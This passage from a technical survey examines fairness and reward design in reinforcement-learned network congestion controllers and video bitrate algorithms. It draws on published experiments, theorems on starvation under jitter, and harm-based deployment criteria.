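Aurora has neither guarantee. Jay and colleagues write that they did no equilibrium analysis of the kind done for PCC, and they name this as a reason to expect unfairness. Another reason is that Aurora's update rule multiplies or divides the sending rate, but none of its inputs show how high that rate is. Two flows at 80 and 20 Mbps with identical measurements would make the same adjustment and stay at a four-to-one ratio. Real flows get slightly different measurements. For example, a flow that arrives when a queue already exists may never observe the base RTT, and so underestimates the queue. The shares can therefore drift, but the rule has no tendency to make them equal.

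The reward makes an unequal split attractive. For example, two senders might compete for a link that carries 500 packets per second, the fastest in Aurora's training.

| | Fair half | Larger share |
|---|---|---|
| Packets delivered per second | 250 | 400 |
| Latency | 50 ms | 150 ms |
| Loss | 0% | 10% |
| Points for throughput | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Penalty for latency | 50 | 150 |
| Penalty for loss | 0 | 200 |
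| Reward | 2,450 | 3,650 |

The larger share scores almost 50% higher, although it triples the latency and the sender loses a tenth of its packets. PCC's score with α = 100 reverses the ranking. The fair half scores about 248, and the larger share scores about −42 because 10% loss is far above the cut-off.

Aurora's penalties also do not grow with the speed of the link. Losing every packet subtracts 2,000 points from the reward, as much as a drop in throughput of 200 packets per second. That drop is 40% of the capacity in this example but only 8% on the 30 Mbps link that Jay and colleagues used as their standard test. Retraining Aurora on faster links with the same weights would strengthen the incentive to tolerate loss.

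This arithmetic describes the reward and does not predict how the trained policy behaves. Aurora trained without other senders on the link, so it could not learn that taking bandwidth from them increases its reward, and it had no reason to learn to leave bandwidth for them.

A policy trained with competitors has the chance to learn that causing losses can make them slow down, which is why Jay and colleagues warned that a policy trained against TCP might cause losses on purpose. Suppose Aurora and a Cubic flow each deliver 250 packets per second. Aurora overfills the buffer for one interval and loses 10% of its packets, which lowers its reward by 200 points. If Cubic also loses a packet, it cuts its window by 30%, which can free as much as 75 packets per second of capacity. Aurora then earns up to 750 extra points in each interval that it holds that capacity. With a discount factor of 0.99,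 those later points count almost in full.

Jay and colleagues raised this as a possibility but did not report seeing it. Tian and colleagues retrained Aurora against TCP, and it took less bandwidth than Cubic, so training against TCP does not always produce an aggressive policy. They measured how the flows divided the link, so their results do not show whether the policy ever caused a loss to its own advantage.

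### Starvation from small differences in delay

PCC's proofs assume that all senders receive accurate signals. Arun and colleagues studied what happens when the measured delay includes jitter, which is delay not caused by the queue at the bottleneck. An operating system that is slow to schedule a program can add a few milliseconds, and a Wi-Fi device that sends acknowledgements in batches can add tens of milliseconds. A sender cannot reliably tell this delay from queueing delay.

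If a controller such as Vegas tries to keep four of its own packets in the queue, those packets take 0.5 ms to pass through the bottleneck at 96 Mbps and 0.05 ms at 960 Mbps. A difference of only 0.45 ms in delay therefore makes the controller settle at very different rates.

Two of these flows could share a 1,056 Mbps link, with one sending at 960 Mbps and the other at 96 Mbps. Together they exactly fill the link, so the queue stays the same length. If the queue adds 0.05 ms to every packet and the slower flow's Wi-Fi adds another 0.45 ms, each flow measures the delay it would find alone on a link whose capacity equals its own sending rate. Both flows are already sending at the rate their rule sets for that delay, so neither changes its rate, and the ten-to-one split can last indefinitely.

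Arun and colleagues proved that this can happen to a large class of controllers. The theorem has three conditions:

- The controller is deterministic, so the same measurements always lead to the same rate.
- It is efficient in a weak sense. Alone on an ideal path, it eventually uses at least some fixed fraction of the link, and 1% is enough.
- It is "delay-convergent". Alone on an ideal path, its RTT settles into a bounded range, and both the top of the range and its width, δ, stay below fixed limits however fast the link is.

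If jitter can exceed twice the largest δ, then for any ratio, however large, there are starting states and a jitter pattern that give one flow that many times the throughput of the other. Arun and colleagues call this starvation.

The general proof follows the Vegas example. Possible link speeds have no upper limit, but the delays at which the controller settles lie in a limited range. In a long enough series of speeds, each many times faster than the last, at least two must therefore lead to almost the same delay. The proof starts one flow in the state it reaches on the slower of these two links and the other in the state it reaches on the faster one. It then combines the links into one and adds just enough jitter for each flow to measure the delays it measured alone. Because the controller is deterministic, both flows keep their old rates.

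A controller is easier to starve when its delay varies less. On a path with a 40 ms base RTT, BBR's delay varies by 10 ms when its pacing rate sets its speed, and Vivace's delay varies by 2 ms. The theorem applies once jitter exceeds 20 ms for BBR or 4 ms for Vivace, and Wi-Fi can produce that much jitter in either case.

The theorem shows only that some bad scenario exists, with jitter that follows whatever pattern the proof requires. Arun and colleagues therefore looked for starvation under plausible conditions by running pairs of flows over an emulated 120 Mbps link.

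| Controller | Difference between the two flows | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Copa | One flow had a single packet with an RTT 1 ms below the true minimum | 8.8 and 95 Mbps |
| BBR | Base RTTs of 40 and 80 ms | 8.3 and 107 Mbps |
| PCC Vivace | One flow received acknowledgements only at multiples of 60 ms | 9.9 and 99.4 Mbps |
| PCC Allegro | One flow lost 2% of its packets at random | 10.3 and 99.1 Mbps |

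The theorem does not strictly cover BBR and PCC, because both make some random choices, but flows using them still starved. The Allegro result involves loss instead of delay and shows how much Allegro's equilibrium proof depends on equal loss rates. When both flows had 2% random loss, they shared the link fairly.

Cubic and Reno, the controllers closest to Jacobson's design, are not delay-convergent, because they keep filling the queue until they lose a packet. Arun and colleagues made one receiver acknowledge packets in groups of up to four. The faster flow then got 2.7 times the throughput of the slower one with Reno and 3.2 times with Cubic. That is unfair, but the slower flow has time to recover when the faster one eventually overfills the link and has to back off. Random loss on only one path is more dangerous to these controllers.

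Arun and colleagues did not test any controller trained by reinforcement learning. A frozen neural network meets the first condition if it always gives the same output for the same measurements. Any useful controller meets the second. The third is harder to establish because it must hold at every link speed above some minimum, including speeds far outside the training range. Aurora's low latency in its designers' tests suggests that it may settle into a narrow range of delay, but a limited set of tests cannot prove that it does so at all those speeds.

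Jitter could also interfere with how newer learned controllers share a link. Astraea relies on its flows experiencing the same queueing delay, and Jury relies on its flows experiencing the same changes in RTT and loss. If jitter affects one flow more than another, neither assumption holds. Experiments are needed to determine whether this would cause starvation or only a mild imbalance.

Arun and colleagues could not rule out that some sophisticated statistic, perhaps one found by machine learning, can separate jitter from queueing delay. But they consider the problem inherently hard because delay patterns vary so much between real paths.

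They also suggest remedies that do not depend on recognising jitter. A controller could let its delay swing by at least half the expected jitter, so that its measurements carry more information, or it could cover only a limited range of speeds. If jitter is at most 10 ms and a two-to-one split between senders is acceptable, the controller needs a 10 ms difference in delay for each doubling of its rate. Ten such steps fit into 100 ms and cover roughly a thousandfold range of speeds. Aurora's designers trained it on only a fivefold range, so a learned controller could in principle use this approach, though it would have a long queue when its rate is low.

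In *Congestion control algorithms are not fair*, an article on the theorem, Arun (2022) pointed out that a controller might avoid starvation by keeping delay bounded without converging to a narrow range. Agarwal, Arun and Seshan have since presented, in *FRCC* (2026), what they call the first controller that provably bounds unfairness despite jitter.

### Judging a newcomer by the harm it does

Equal sharing is a hard standard to impose on a new controller when widely used ones can be so unfair, and designers have had to make their own case for deployment. Dong and colleagues argued that PCC's unfriendliness to TCP was comparable to other selfish practices already common on the Internet. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) note in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index* that others have excused unfairness to Cubic on the grounds that Cubic is not even fair to itself.

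Ware and colleagues object to using fairness measures as a test for deployment. One reason is that these measures ignore which flow gets the larger share. Jain's index is 0.61 whether an established flow gets 90 Mbps and a newcomer gets 10, or the reverse, but existing users have grounds for complaint only when the newcomer gets the 90. The index also measures only throughput, while delay may harm a video call more.

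They propose to measure harm, the proportion by which a newcomer worsens an existing flow's performance. Let x be the flow's performance alone and y its performance alongside the newcomer. For measures such as throughput, where more is better, harm is (x − y)/x. For measures such as delay, where less is better, it is (y − x)/y. Both formulas give 0 for no harm and approach 1 for the worst harm. In their example, a roommate's file transfer reduces a video call's throughput from 15 to 10 Mbps and raises its latency from 40 to 50 ms, so the throughput harm is 0.33 and the latency harm is 0.2.

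A newcomer is acceptable if it harms flows of an established controller no more than those flows already harm each other. Ware and colleagues considered three ways to make this precise:

- **Worst case.** The newcomer may do as much harm as any existing kind of traffic does. They rejected this as too loose, because one rare kind of traffic that starves others would justify a newcomer that always does.
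- **Equivalent.** The newcomer may do no more harm than the established controller would do with the same traffic. They found this too strict. If large transfers usually take 75% of a link and small ones 25%, small transfers with a new controller could never improve on 25%.
- **Symmetric.** Between two given kinds of traffic, the newcomer may do as much harm as either already does to the other. They preferred this rule, and said that it needed further work.

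The sender that took 400 of 500 packets per second would fail this test against a Cubic download. The download gets 500 packets per second alone and 250 beside a second Cubic download, a harm of 0.5. Beside the sender it gets 100, a harm of 0.8. The same sender could pass on delay. It raises a video call's latency from 50 to 150 ms, a harm of 0.67, but a Cubic download that fills the same buffer does equal harm. The rule lets a new controller do as much damage as current ones do, and it becomes stricter only as less harmful ones replace them.

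Formally, the rule applies to every network and every kind of traffic, so no laboratory can test it in full. Ware and colleagues left open which kinds of traffic to test, whether to judge by average or worst results, and whether anyone should enforce the limit.

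## Independent laboratory comparisons of congestion controllers

Independent laboratories can test a controller on networks that its designers left out. Mazilu and colleagues at the University of Sussex did this in 404 hours of tests, sending 6,270 flows over emulated links. They tested three controllers trained by reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea), one that learns online (PCC Vivace), and two written by hand (Cubic and BBRv3).

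The comparisons used the trained networks that the designers had released, so the results describe the published policies themselves. Most tests had a 100 Mbps bottleneck and were run five times. The buffer held 0.2, 1 or 4 times the bandwidth-delay product. At a base RTT of 40 ms, full buffers of these sizes add 8, 40 and 160 ms of delay.

The three researchers left Aurora out. Two of them, Giacomoni and Parisis, had tested it in a 2024 study and found that its flows took almost all the bandwidth from competing flows, whether those used Aurora or TCP.

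### Flows that run the same controller

Mazilu and colleagues ran pairs of flows with the same controller and divided the slower flow's goodput, the rate at which useful data reaches the application, by the faster flow's. They used only the last 500 round trips of each run so that the flows had time to settle. With a buffer of one BDP, Orca's ratio was consistently below 0.5, so one flow got more than twice as much goodput as the other. Cubic shared the same links far more evenly. Orca's learned adjustments probably undo part of Cubic's fairness, as Jury's designers had argued. Their average Jain's index of 0.91 for Orca is consistent with this result, because a two-to-one split between two flows gives an index of 0.9.

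Orca's flows got more equal shares of the bandwidth with the other two buffer sizes. With the largest buffer, Orca was fairer than Cubic at some RTTs, partly because Cubic was less fair than it was with smaller buffers. A large buffer takes longer to overflow, so Cubic flows have fewer of the losses that even out their shares.

Astraea shared bandwidth almost equally at base RTTs up to 140 ms, the longest in its training, but its fairness declined between 160 and 200 ms. When the researchers varied the link's speed, Astraea was the fairest of all the controllers between 40 and 100 Mbps, but it was less fair at speeds outside its training range.

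Astraea did especially well when the two flows had different RTTs. The flows got nearly equal goodput even when one had a base RTT of 20 ms and the other had a base RTT of up to 200 ms. Astraea adjusts at fixed time intervals, and its fairness reward does not depend on RTT. Vivace adjusts once per round trip, and its short-RTT flow dominated at every buffer size.

Sage was fair with buffers of one and four BDPs, but its results varied widely between runs with the smallest buffer, which was outside its training range. It was also slow to reach fairness. In one test with an 80 ms base RTT, its flows reached equal shares only 110 seconds into the run, too late to benefit a download lasting a few seconds.

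The hand-written controllers also failed in some tests. With the largest buffer, a second BBRv3 flow often left its start-up phase too early and never caught up. With a one-BDP buffer and unequal RTTs, the BBRv3 flow with the longer RTT starved the other.

Mazilu and colleagues also tested a layout that was not used to train any of the learned policies. One long flow crossed three 100 Mbps links in a row, and each link also carried one local flow. Equal sharing would give each flow 50 Mbps. Proportional fairness, another common standard, would give the long flow 25 Mbps and each local flow 75 Mbps, because the long flow uses capacity on three links. Cubic and BBRv3 came close to proportional fairness. Among the learned controllers, only Astraea did so at every buffer size, provided that the RTT was within its training range. Sage's long flow sometimes got more than the local flows, while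 Orca's got less than 25 Mbps when buffers were small.

### Flows that compete with Cubic

A new controller would share links mostly with flows that use other controllers. To test this situation, Mazilu and colleagues started one flow of each controller on a 100 Mbps link with a 30 ms base RTT and then added a growing number of Cubic flows. The table compares the tested flow's goodput with that of the average Cubic flow.

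| Controller | Buffer of 0.2 BDP | Buffer of 1 BDP | Buffer of 4 BDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Close to 100 times as much | Friendlier than with the small buffer | Less than Cubic |
| Sage | 1 to 100 times as much | Closer to equal | Closer to equal |
| Astraea | At least 10 times as much | Friendly | Friendly, but gives up more |
| PCC Vivace | Friendly | Friendly | Friendly |
| BBRv3 | 2 to 3 times as much | 2 to 3 times as much | Even more than that |

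"Friendly" here means that the tested flow took no more than Cubic did, even if it took much less.

When a single Cubic flow shares the link with an Orca flow that gets 100 times as much throughput, the Cubic flow gets about 1 Mbps. It would get nearly 100 Mbps alone, so the harm as defined by Ware and colleagues is 0.99, compared with about 0.5 from a second Cubic flow. The likely cause is that a small buffer overflows often and Orca does not slow down enough to let Cubic recover from its losses.

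Liao and colleagues, who designed Astraea, had tested its friendliness on a link with the same speed and RTT, but only with a buffer of one BDP. Mazilu and colleagues confirmed that result, and found the tenfold advantage when they made the buffer five times smaller. Astraea had been trained with buffers from 0.1 to 16 BDPs, a range that includes this smaller size. However, its competitors in training were other Astraea flows. A policy can face a type of competitor that was absent from its training even when every property of the link is within its training range.

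The evidence on Astraea in small buffers is somewhat inconsistent. In a separate test with one Cubic flow and the same relative buffer size, Astraea was friendly at most RTTs. The tests differed in the number of Cubic flows and in the RTT, and the researchers did not isolate the cause of the different results.

With large buffers, the learned controllers had the opposite problem and lost bandwidth to Cubic. Cubic fills the buffer, which raises delay, and Astraea then reduces its window because its reward penalises delay. In the tests with one Cubic flow, Cubic took nearly all the bandwidth once the base RTT exceeded 140 ms with a one-BDP buffer, or 60 ms with a four-BDP buffer. Sage also lost almost all its bandwidth to a single Cubic flow, even when Sage had started first. Yielding to Cubic protects other people's traffic, but it gives a company little reason to adopt the controller and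 some reason to retrain it to be more aggressive.

Orca's behaviour also depended on which flow started first. With a base RTT of 100 ms and a one-BDP buffer, Orca dominated if it started before Cubic, but the two reached equal shares if Cubic started first. Mazilu and colleagues think this happens because Orca relies on the lowest RTT and highest bandwidth it has observed, and it cannot measure either correctly on a link that Cubic has already filled. A test with only one starting order could have made Orca look either fair or very unfair, depending on the order chosen.

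BBRv3 was unfair to Cubic in many of the same settings, so the problem is not limited to learned controllers. In the tests with one Cubic flow, BBRv3 dominated with buffers of 0.2 and 1 BDP, though less so at short RTTs. Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report results that fit this pattern in *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno*. They ran BBRv3 against Cubic with base RTTs of 30 and 40 ms on FABRIC, a national research network where experimenters can build their own links. BBRv3 took close to its fair share when the buffer was small and less when it was large.

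An earlier test by Zeynali and colleagues, with a base RTT of 100 ms and a one-BDP buffer, found BBRv3 even less fair than the first version of BBR. Sarpkaya and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the RTT. After a loss, Cubic takes much longer to rebuild its window on a long path, and BBRv3 can take the free capacity in the meantime. They cite an estimate that versions of BBR account for about 40% of Internet traffic by volume, so learned controllers would enter a network that is already quite unfair. But with the smallest buffer, Astraea took at least ten times Cubic's share and Orca close to a hundred times, compared with two to three times for BBRv3.

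### When the path changes

Supporters of learned congestion control mainly hope that these controllers will adapt to changing networks. Mazilu and colleagues tested this with a single flow on a link whose capacity and base RTT changed every ten seconds for five minutes. They drew each capacity from between 1 and 100 Mbps and each base RTT from between 20 and 200 ms. They repeated the test 50 times and gave every controller the same sequences of changes.

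Cubic made the best use of the link, followed by BBRv3. Vivace and all three controllers trained by reinforcement learning did much worse. Astraea achieved less than half the possible goodput, and Sage had the lowest average.

Orca and Astraea estimate congestion by comparing the current RTT with the lowest they have measured on the connection. Suppose traffic moves to a longer route and the base RTT rises from 20 ms to 120 ms. No queue has formed, but the current RTT is now six times the recorded minimum, as it would be if the flow were waiting behind 100 ms of queued packets. The policy shrinks its window when it should enlarge it, because a 50 Mbps link needs 125 KB in transit at 20 ms and 750 KB at 120 ms. Slowing down does not bring the RTT back to 20 ms, so the false signal persists.

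The controller lowers its recorded minimum RTT as soon as the base RTT falls but does not raise it when the base RTT rises, so the recorded value can become too low but not too high. In this test it soon became misleading, because the base RTT averaged 110 ms while the lowest of the first five random values would typically be around 50 ms. Cubic does not use a minimum RTT, and BBR regularly remeasures it.

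Mazilu and colleagues inferred this explanation from plots of sending rates, and they warn that nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from such a neural network. The plots fit the explanation. In one run, Orca's rate collapsed just as the base RTT jumped, and Orca failed to respond to a sudden increase in capacity ten seconds later.

Sage's failure probably has more to do with its training data. The recordings included changes in capacity, but only by a few fixed multiples, and no changes in base RTT. Astraea was not trained on links that changed during a session. Liao and colleagues tested it on a recorded mobile link whose capacity varied within milliseconds. It followed those changes quickly, but the base RTT stayed at 40 ms throughout.

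Few fixed-line connections change as sharply as the links in the Sussex test, so the result matters more for low-orbit satellite connections, whose path length keeps changing. The test also shows that a controller can adapt well to one kind of change and fail to adapt to another.

### Low delay and resistance to random loss

The learned controllers did better on delay. In tests with four flows of the same kind, Sage added the least delay of all the controllers, and Astraea also added little. Cubic and BBRv3 built long queues when the buffer was large enough. At a base RTT of 20 ms, nearly all the controllers used most of the link, so Sage and Astraea gave up little throughput for their low delay. Orca added the most delay of the three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, although its reward also penalises delay. With the smallest buffer, it resent many packets, which reduced its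 goodput.

These low delays depend on what other traffic is on the link, because one Cubic flow can fill the queue that all the flows share. Sarpkaya and colleagues found that BBR also kept delay low only when it did not share a buffer with Cubic or a similar controller.

The learned controllers' other strength was tolerating random loss. Mazilu and colleagues repeated the changing-link test with a constant base RTT of 100 ms and a random loss rate between 0% and 5%, redrawn every ten seconds. Cubic's rate stayed very low. BBRv3's rate collapsed too, because the average loss of 2.5% exceeded the 2% it tolerates. Orca, Sage and Astraea all did slightly better than in the test without loss. Their improvement also supports the explanation based on an outdated minimum RTT, since the base RTT no longer changed.

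Vivace did better than all three in this test, so a controller does not need a trained neural network to withstand random loss.

Resistance to loss can also harm other traffic. Mazilu and colleagues suspect that the delay Orca causes comes from its resistance to loss and its aggressive sending.

### Reproducing published results

Outsiders can run such tests only if they have the controllers. Mazilu and colleagues listed 13 designs based on reinforcement learning and found public code for six of them, including Aurora, Orca, Sage and Astraea. Jury's designers had not released its code by the time of the study, so the claim that Jury stays fair far outside its training range is still supported only by their own tests.

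Sage's designers released it only inside a ready-made version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That version did not run directly on the Sussex group's computer, so the group ran it in a virtual machine. As a check, they ran the other controllers in the same virtual machine and got results consistent with their main tests. Vivace has two versions that behave very differently, one inside the kernel and one outside it. The group used the version outside the kernel because the other gave inconsistent results.

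The researchers reproduced some of the earlier results. Orca behaved much as it had in the 2024 study, even though they had changed their hardware. The only exception was that two Orca flows shared bandwidth more fairly than before in the test with the smallest buffer.

The most serious disagreement concerns Astraea. Liao and colleagues reported that flows received nearly equal shares of bandwidth even with a 200 ms RTT. In the Sussex tests, four Astraea flows at 200 ms quickly settled into very unequal shares, with the first flow keeping far more than the later ones. Even at 20 ms, well inside the training range, not all the flows reached equal shares.

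Mazilu and colleagues suspect that the fair queueing in Astraea's published configuration files explains the disagreement, but they are not certain. In some tests by Astraea's designers, Aurora starved other flows, which fair queueing would normally have prevented. The setting may therefore have been active only in some tests, or something else may explain the disagreement. The designers could settle the question by rerunning their fairness tests with an ordinary shared queue.

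### Retraining Aurora to share

Because Aurora's code is public and its neural network is small, other people can retrain it cheaply. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, a report for a university course, tried three modest changes to its training:

- They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a flow's throughput exceeded its estimated fair share.
- They gave the policy two more inputs, an estimate of the number of competing flows and an estimate of its own share of the link.
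- They made the reward's penalty for packet loss four times as large.

The researchers built a simplified simulator with one shared queue and trained each version only once. They ran a modified flow against an ordinary Aurora flow that started later, and then against a Cubic flow. The table gives averages over 50 simulated sessions.

| Change | Jain's index with Aurora | Throughput relative to Cubic | Harm to Cubic |
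|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 9.5 times | 0.24 |
| Penalty above fair share | 0.876 | 13.0 times | 0.33 |
| Two more inputs | 0.863 | 11.4 times | 0.28 |
| Larger loss penalty | 0.873 | 5.2 times | 0.12 |

Mbrice and Liu conclude that a modest penalty above the fair share gives the best fairness. But two unmodified Aurora flows scored higher than any modified version. Each modified flow also competed with an unmodified one, so the test does not show how two modified flows would share a link.

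The index also doesn't show which flow gets more bandwidth. It is almost the same for both strategies, but with the fair-share penalty, the modified flow got 2.3 Mbps and ordinary Aurora got 1.3. With the larger loss penalty, the modified flow got 1.3 Mbps and ordinary Aurora got 2.2.

The fair-share penalty may have failed because of how it estimates capacity. Each flow multiplies its own sending rate by the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged, so a flow that loses no packets estimates a capacity equal to its sending rate, whatever the link can carry. With two flows, half of that flow's throughput then counts as excess, even when its actual share of the link is tiny. A very strong penalty did much worse, lowering the index to 0.638. Mbrice and Liu suggest that this policy learned to speed up before its competitor arrived, but each setting had only one training run, so the drop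 could also be due to chance.

Quadrupling the loss penalty helped Cubic most, but most of the freed capacity went unused. The modified flow's throughput was 0.68 Mbps lower than ordinary Aurora's, and Cubic's rose by only 0.13 Mbps. The harm varied so much between sessions that its standard deviation was larger than the differences between strategies.

Unmodified Aurora got 9.5 times Cubic's throughput, but Cubic lost on average only 24% of the throughput it would have had alone. Cubic must therefore have already been doing badly on many of these links, probably because of random loss. The Sussex friendliness tests had no random loss, so the large ratios there reflect bandwidth that Cubic would otherwise have used.

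Mbrice and Liu could not reproduce the severe unfairness between Aurora flows that Liao and colleagues had observed. They suggest that random loss of up to 5% in training made their version cautious. This explanation is unconvincing because the original Aurora was trained with the same range of loss. The test links differed far more. Mbrice and Liu's simulated flows shared about 3.5 Mbps, within Aurora's training range, while Liao and colleagues used an 80 Mbps link with a very large buffer. Running the same trained policy on both kinds of link would show whether Aurora becomes unfair only on links much faster than those in its training.

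## Learned bitrate selection in simulation

Bitrate selection is easier to simulate than congestion control, because a simulated video player mostly needs a record of throughput and some arithmetic for the buffer. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) presents a system that trains a neural network in such a simulation to pick the quality of each video chunk. Later researchers often use Pensieve as a baseline.

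### How Pensieve works

After each download, Pensieve's neural network receives six kinds of input:

- the throughput during each of the last eight downloads
- the time each of those downloads took
- the size of the next chunk at every available quality
- the number of seconds of video in the buffer
- the bitrate of the last chunk
- the number of chunks left in the video

The network outputs a probability for each available bitrate. It is small, with 128 filters that detect patterns in the throughput history and one hidden layer of 128 units. A version that received only the last chunk's throughput did clearly worse than one that received the last eight, but extending the history to 16 chunks raised the score by only 1%.

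Like Astraea, Pensieve trains a critic alongside its policy, which is called the actor. The critic estimates V(s), the total discounted reward that the policy can expect from a state s. After each chunk, the training program calculates the advantage of the chosen bitrate:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward for the chunk, s and s′ are the states before and after the download, and γ is 0.99. Training makes choices with a positive A more likely and choices with a negative A less likely.

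Suppose the last chunk had a bitrate of 1 Mbps and the critic values the current state at 20. The reward is the bitrate minus the size of any change from the last chunk's bitrate, so another chunk at 1 Mbps earns 1 point and a chunk at 3 Mbps earns 3 − 2 = 1 point. The smaller chunk leaves a fuller buffer, and the critic values the resulting state at 20, compared with 18 for the larger chunk. With a discount factor of 0.99, the advantages are 1 + 0.99 × 20 − 20 = 0.8 for the smaller chunk and 1 + 0.99 × 18 − 20 = −1.18 for the larger one. The policy therefore learns to choose the smaller chunk, even though the immediate rewards are equal.

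Sixteen copies of the policy stream video over different traces at once and send their experience to a central program. Early in training, this program gives a bonus for spreading probability over several bitrates, so that the policy keeps trying alternatives. Training takes about four hours, and afterwards the player needs only the actor.

The simulator calculates how long a chunk takes to download at the throughput in the trace and updates the buffer accordingly, without modeling packets. This lets Pensieve go through 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes.

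This shortcut assumes that every download uses the full capacity in the trace, but real TCP connections do not always do so. A player pauses its requests when its buffer is full, and the server may then go back to slow start. A small chunk can finish downloading before the server has returned to full speed. On an emulated 6 Mbps link, Mao and colleagues found that players requesting lower bitrates got lower throughput for this reason. They made the real system match the simulator by turning off the return to slow start on their server. The simulator would be less accurate for a streaming service that left it on.

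### What the reward counts as good

Pensieve's reward is a QoE score. In its simplest form, the score for a video of N chunks is

QoE = (R₁ + … + R_N) − μ(T₁ + … + T_N) − (|R₂ − R₁| + … + |R_N − R_(N−1)|),

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n in Mbps, Tₙ is the rebuffering time during its download in seconds, and μ is a weight that the designer chooses. The last part penalises changes in bitrate.

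Suppose a player has seven seconds of video in its buffer, the connection delivers 2 Mbps, and each chunk lasts four seconds. If the player requests chunks at 3, 3 and 1 Mbps, the first takes six seconds to download and leaves five seconds in the buffer. The second also takes six seconds, so playback stops for one second. The bitrates add up to 7. Subtracting 2 for the change in bitrate and μ for the one-second stall gives a score of 5 − μ. Three chunks at 1 Mbps cause no rebuffering and score 3.

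The first plan is better if μ is below 2, and the second is better if μ is above 2, even though the network and the video are the same. By setting this weight, the designer decides which plan counts as good, and training then produces a policy that follows that choice. If real viewers would rather have a sharp picture and a short pause, the policy cannot learn this, because no viewers take part in the training.

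Mao and colleagues set μ to 4.3, so the first plan scores 0.7 and the second scores much higher. The highest bitrate in their test video was also 4.3 Mbps, so one second of rebuffering cancels the value of one chunk at that bitrate. *Grounding Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies in Network Control* (2025) still uses a weight of 4.3, on the grounds that viewers mind rebuffering more than changes in bitrate.

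Mao and colleagues also trained separate policies for two other scores. The first uses the logarithm of the bitrate, so going from 0.3 to 0.6 Mbps adds as much to the score as going from 2 to 4 Mbps. Its rebuffering weight is 2.66. The second strongly favours high-definition video, giving 1 to 3 points for the three lowest bitrates and 12 to 20 for the three highest. Its rebuffering weight is 8.

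### Pensieve's reported gains

Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve in simulation, but they ran their main tests with a real video player in a web browser, over an emulated link with an 80 ms RTT. They used 1,000 traces of US broadband connections and 1,000 traces of 3G connections recorded on phones in buses, trains and other vehicles in Norway. Each trace lasted 320 seconds. They trained on 80% of the traces and tested on the rest.

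RobustMPC, a cautious variant of model predictive control, was the strongest hand-written algorithm compared with Pensieve. On the broadband traces, Pensieve's average score was higher than RobustMPC's by 15.5% with the simple formula, 18.9% with the logarithmic one and 24.6% with the high-definition one. Much of the gain came from less rebuffering, which Pensieve reduced by 10.6% to 32.8% depending on the formula. Ordinary model predictive control, which lacks RobustMPC's caution, could do worse than a rule that picks the highest bitrate below the forecast throughput.

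Pensieve's lead was largest on the high-definition score because that score rewards long-term planning. In one session, Pensieve downloaded chunks at the lowest bitrate until it had a large buffer, then jumped straight to high definition and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. RobustMPC plans only five chunks ahead and never built up enough buffer to do this. The earlier example shows the same benefit. If the player requests the 1 Mbps chunk first and then the two 3 Mbps chunks, it never rebuffers and scores 5, better than either of the other plans at any positive weight.

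Mao and colleagues also calculated the best score a player could get if it knew all future throughput, and Pensieve came within 9.6% to 14.3% of it. Real players can't know this, so the researchers also built a simulation in which download times followed a known random process, which let them compute the best policy for a player without foresight. Pensieve came within 0.2% of that policy. There may be little room to improve on Pensieve on networks like those it was trained on.

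The evidence on unfamiliar networks was weaker. A version of Pensieve trained only on artificial traces still beat RobustMPC, and scored 1.6% to 10.8% below the version trained on real ones. But the two sets of traces covered similar speeds, because the artificial traces averaged 0.2 to 4.3 Mbps and the researchers had excluded real traces that averaged more than 6 Mbps or ever fell below 0.2 Mbps. Pensieve also did best on a mobile network, a café's Wi-Fi and a connection between Shanghai and Boston, though each algorithm played the video only ten times on each network.

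Other researchers later tested Pensieve on real viewers in a randomised trial. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that Pensieve usually did worse than a simple buffer-based rule when the test networks differed from the training networks.

### Training where the policy falls behind

Training on a wider range of networks, an obvious remedy, can reduce a learned policy's advantage over other methods. In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained Pensieve's policy on three increasingly wide ranges of simulated conditions. In the narrowest, the maximum bandwidth was between 2 and 5 Mbps and the player's buffer held 2 to 10 seconds. In the widest, the bandwidth went up to 1,000 Mbps and the buffer up to 100 seconds. The policy's lead over model predictive control shrank as the range grew, even though each test used conditions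 from the same range as the training.

Xia and colleagues think this happens because each training step uses only a few dozen randomly chosen conditions. When the range of conditions is wide, one batch may consist mostly of slow connections and the next mostly of fast ones, so the two batches change the policy in different directions.

Their system, Genet, chooses the training conditions automatically. It uses curriculum learning, which changes the training material as the learner improves. Genet repeats three steps:

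1. It trains the policy for ten iterations on the current mix of conditions.
2. It looks for conditions in which a hand-written algorithm beats the policy by the widest margin. For a set of conditions p, it calculates Gap(p) = R_rule(p) − R_policy(p), the difference between their average rewards over ten simulated connections. A search method called Bayesian optimisation uses the gaps found so far to decide which conditions to try next, and stops after 15 tries.
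3. It adds the conditions with the largest gap to the mix. They make up 30% of new training sessions, and the previous mix makes up the other 70%.

A higher score from the hand-written algorithm proves that the policy's result can be improved. A large gap to perfect foresight does not, because the connection may be too erratic for any practical algorithm to do well. In one example, this gap was largest on traces whose bandwidth changed at least every two seconds. More training on those traces barely improved the policy's results on them, and worsened its results on a second set of traces with larger but slower changes. Training on the second set improved the results on both.

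In 200 new simulated environments from the widest range, Genet's policy scored 8% to 25% higher than ordinarily trained policies. It also did better on real broadband and mobile traces after training only on artificial ones. The method depends on a competent hand-written algorithm. When Xia and colleagues used a deliberately bad one that chose the highest bitrate during rebuffering, the policy soon beat it everywhere and the search found no useful conditions.

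Xia and colleagues also tested Genet on five real Internet paths, where it scored higher than both model predictive control and a buffer-based rule. They used a rebuffering weight of 10, compared with 4.3 for Pensieve. On the first path, model predictive control averaged 3.98 Mbps with 0.03 seconds of rebuffering per chunk, and Genet averaged 3.87 Mbps with 0.006 seconds. These sessions give Genet a score of 3.77 and model predictive control 3.66. If the weight is lowered to 4.3, model predictive control leads by 3.83 to 3.80, though Genet stays ahead on the other four paths. Genet was trained with the higher weight, so a version trained with 4.3 might have won on the first path too.

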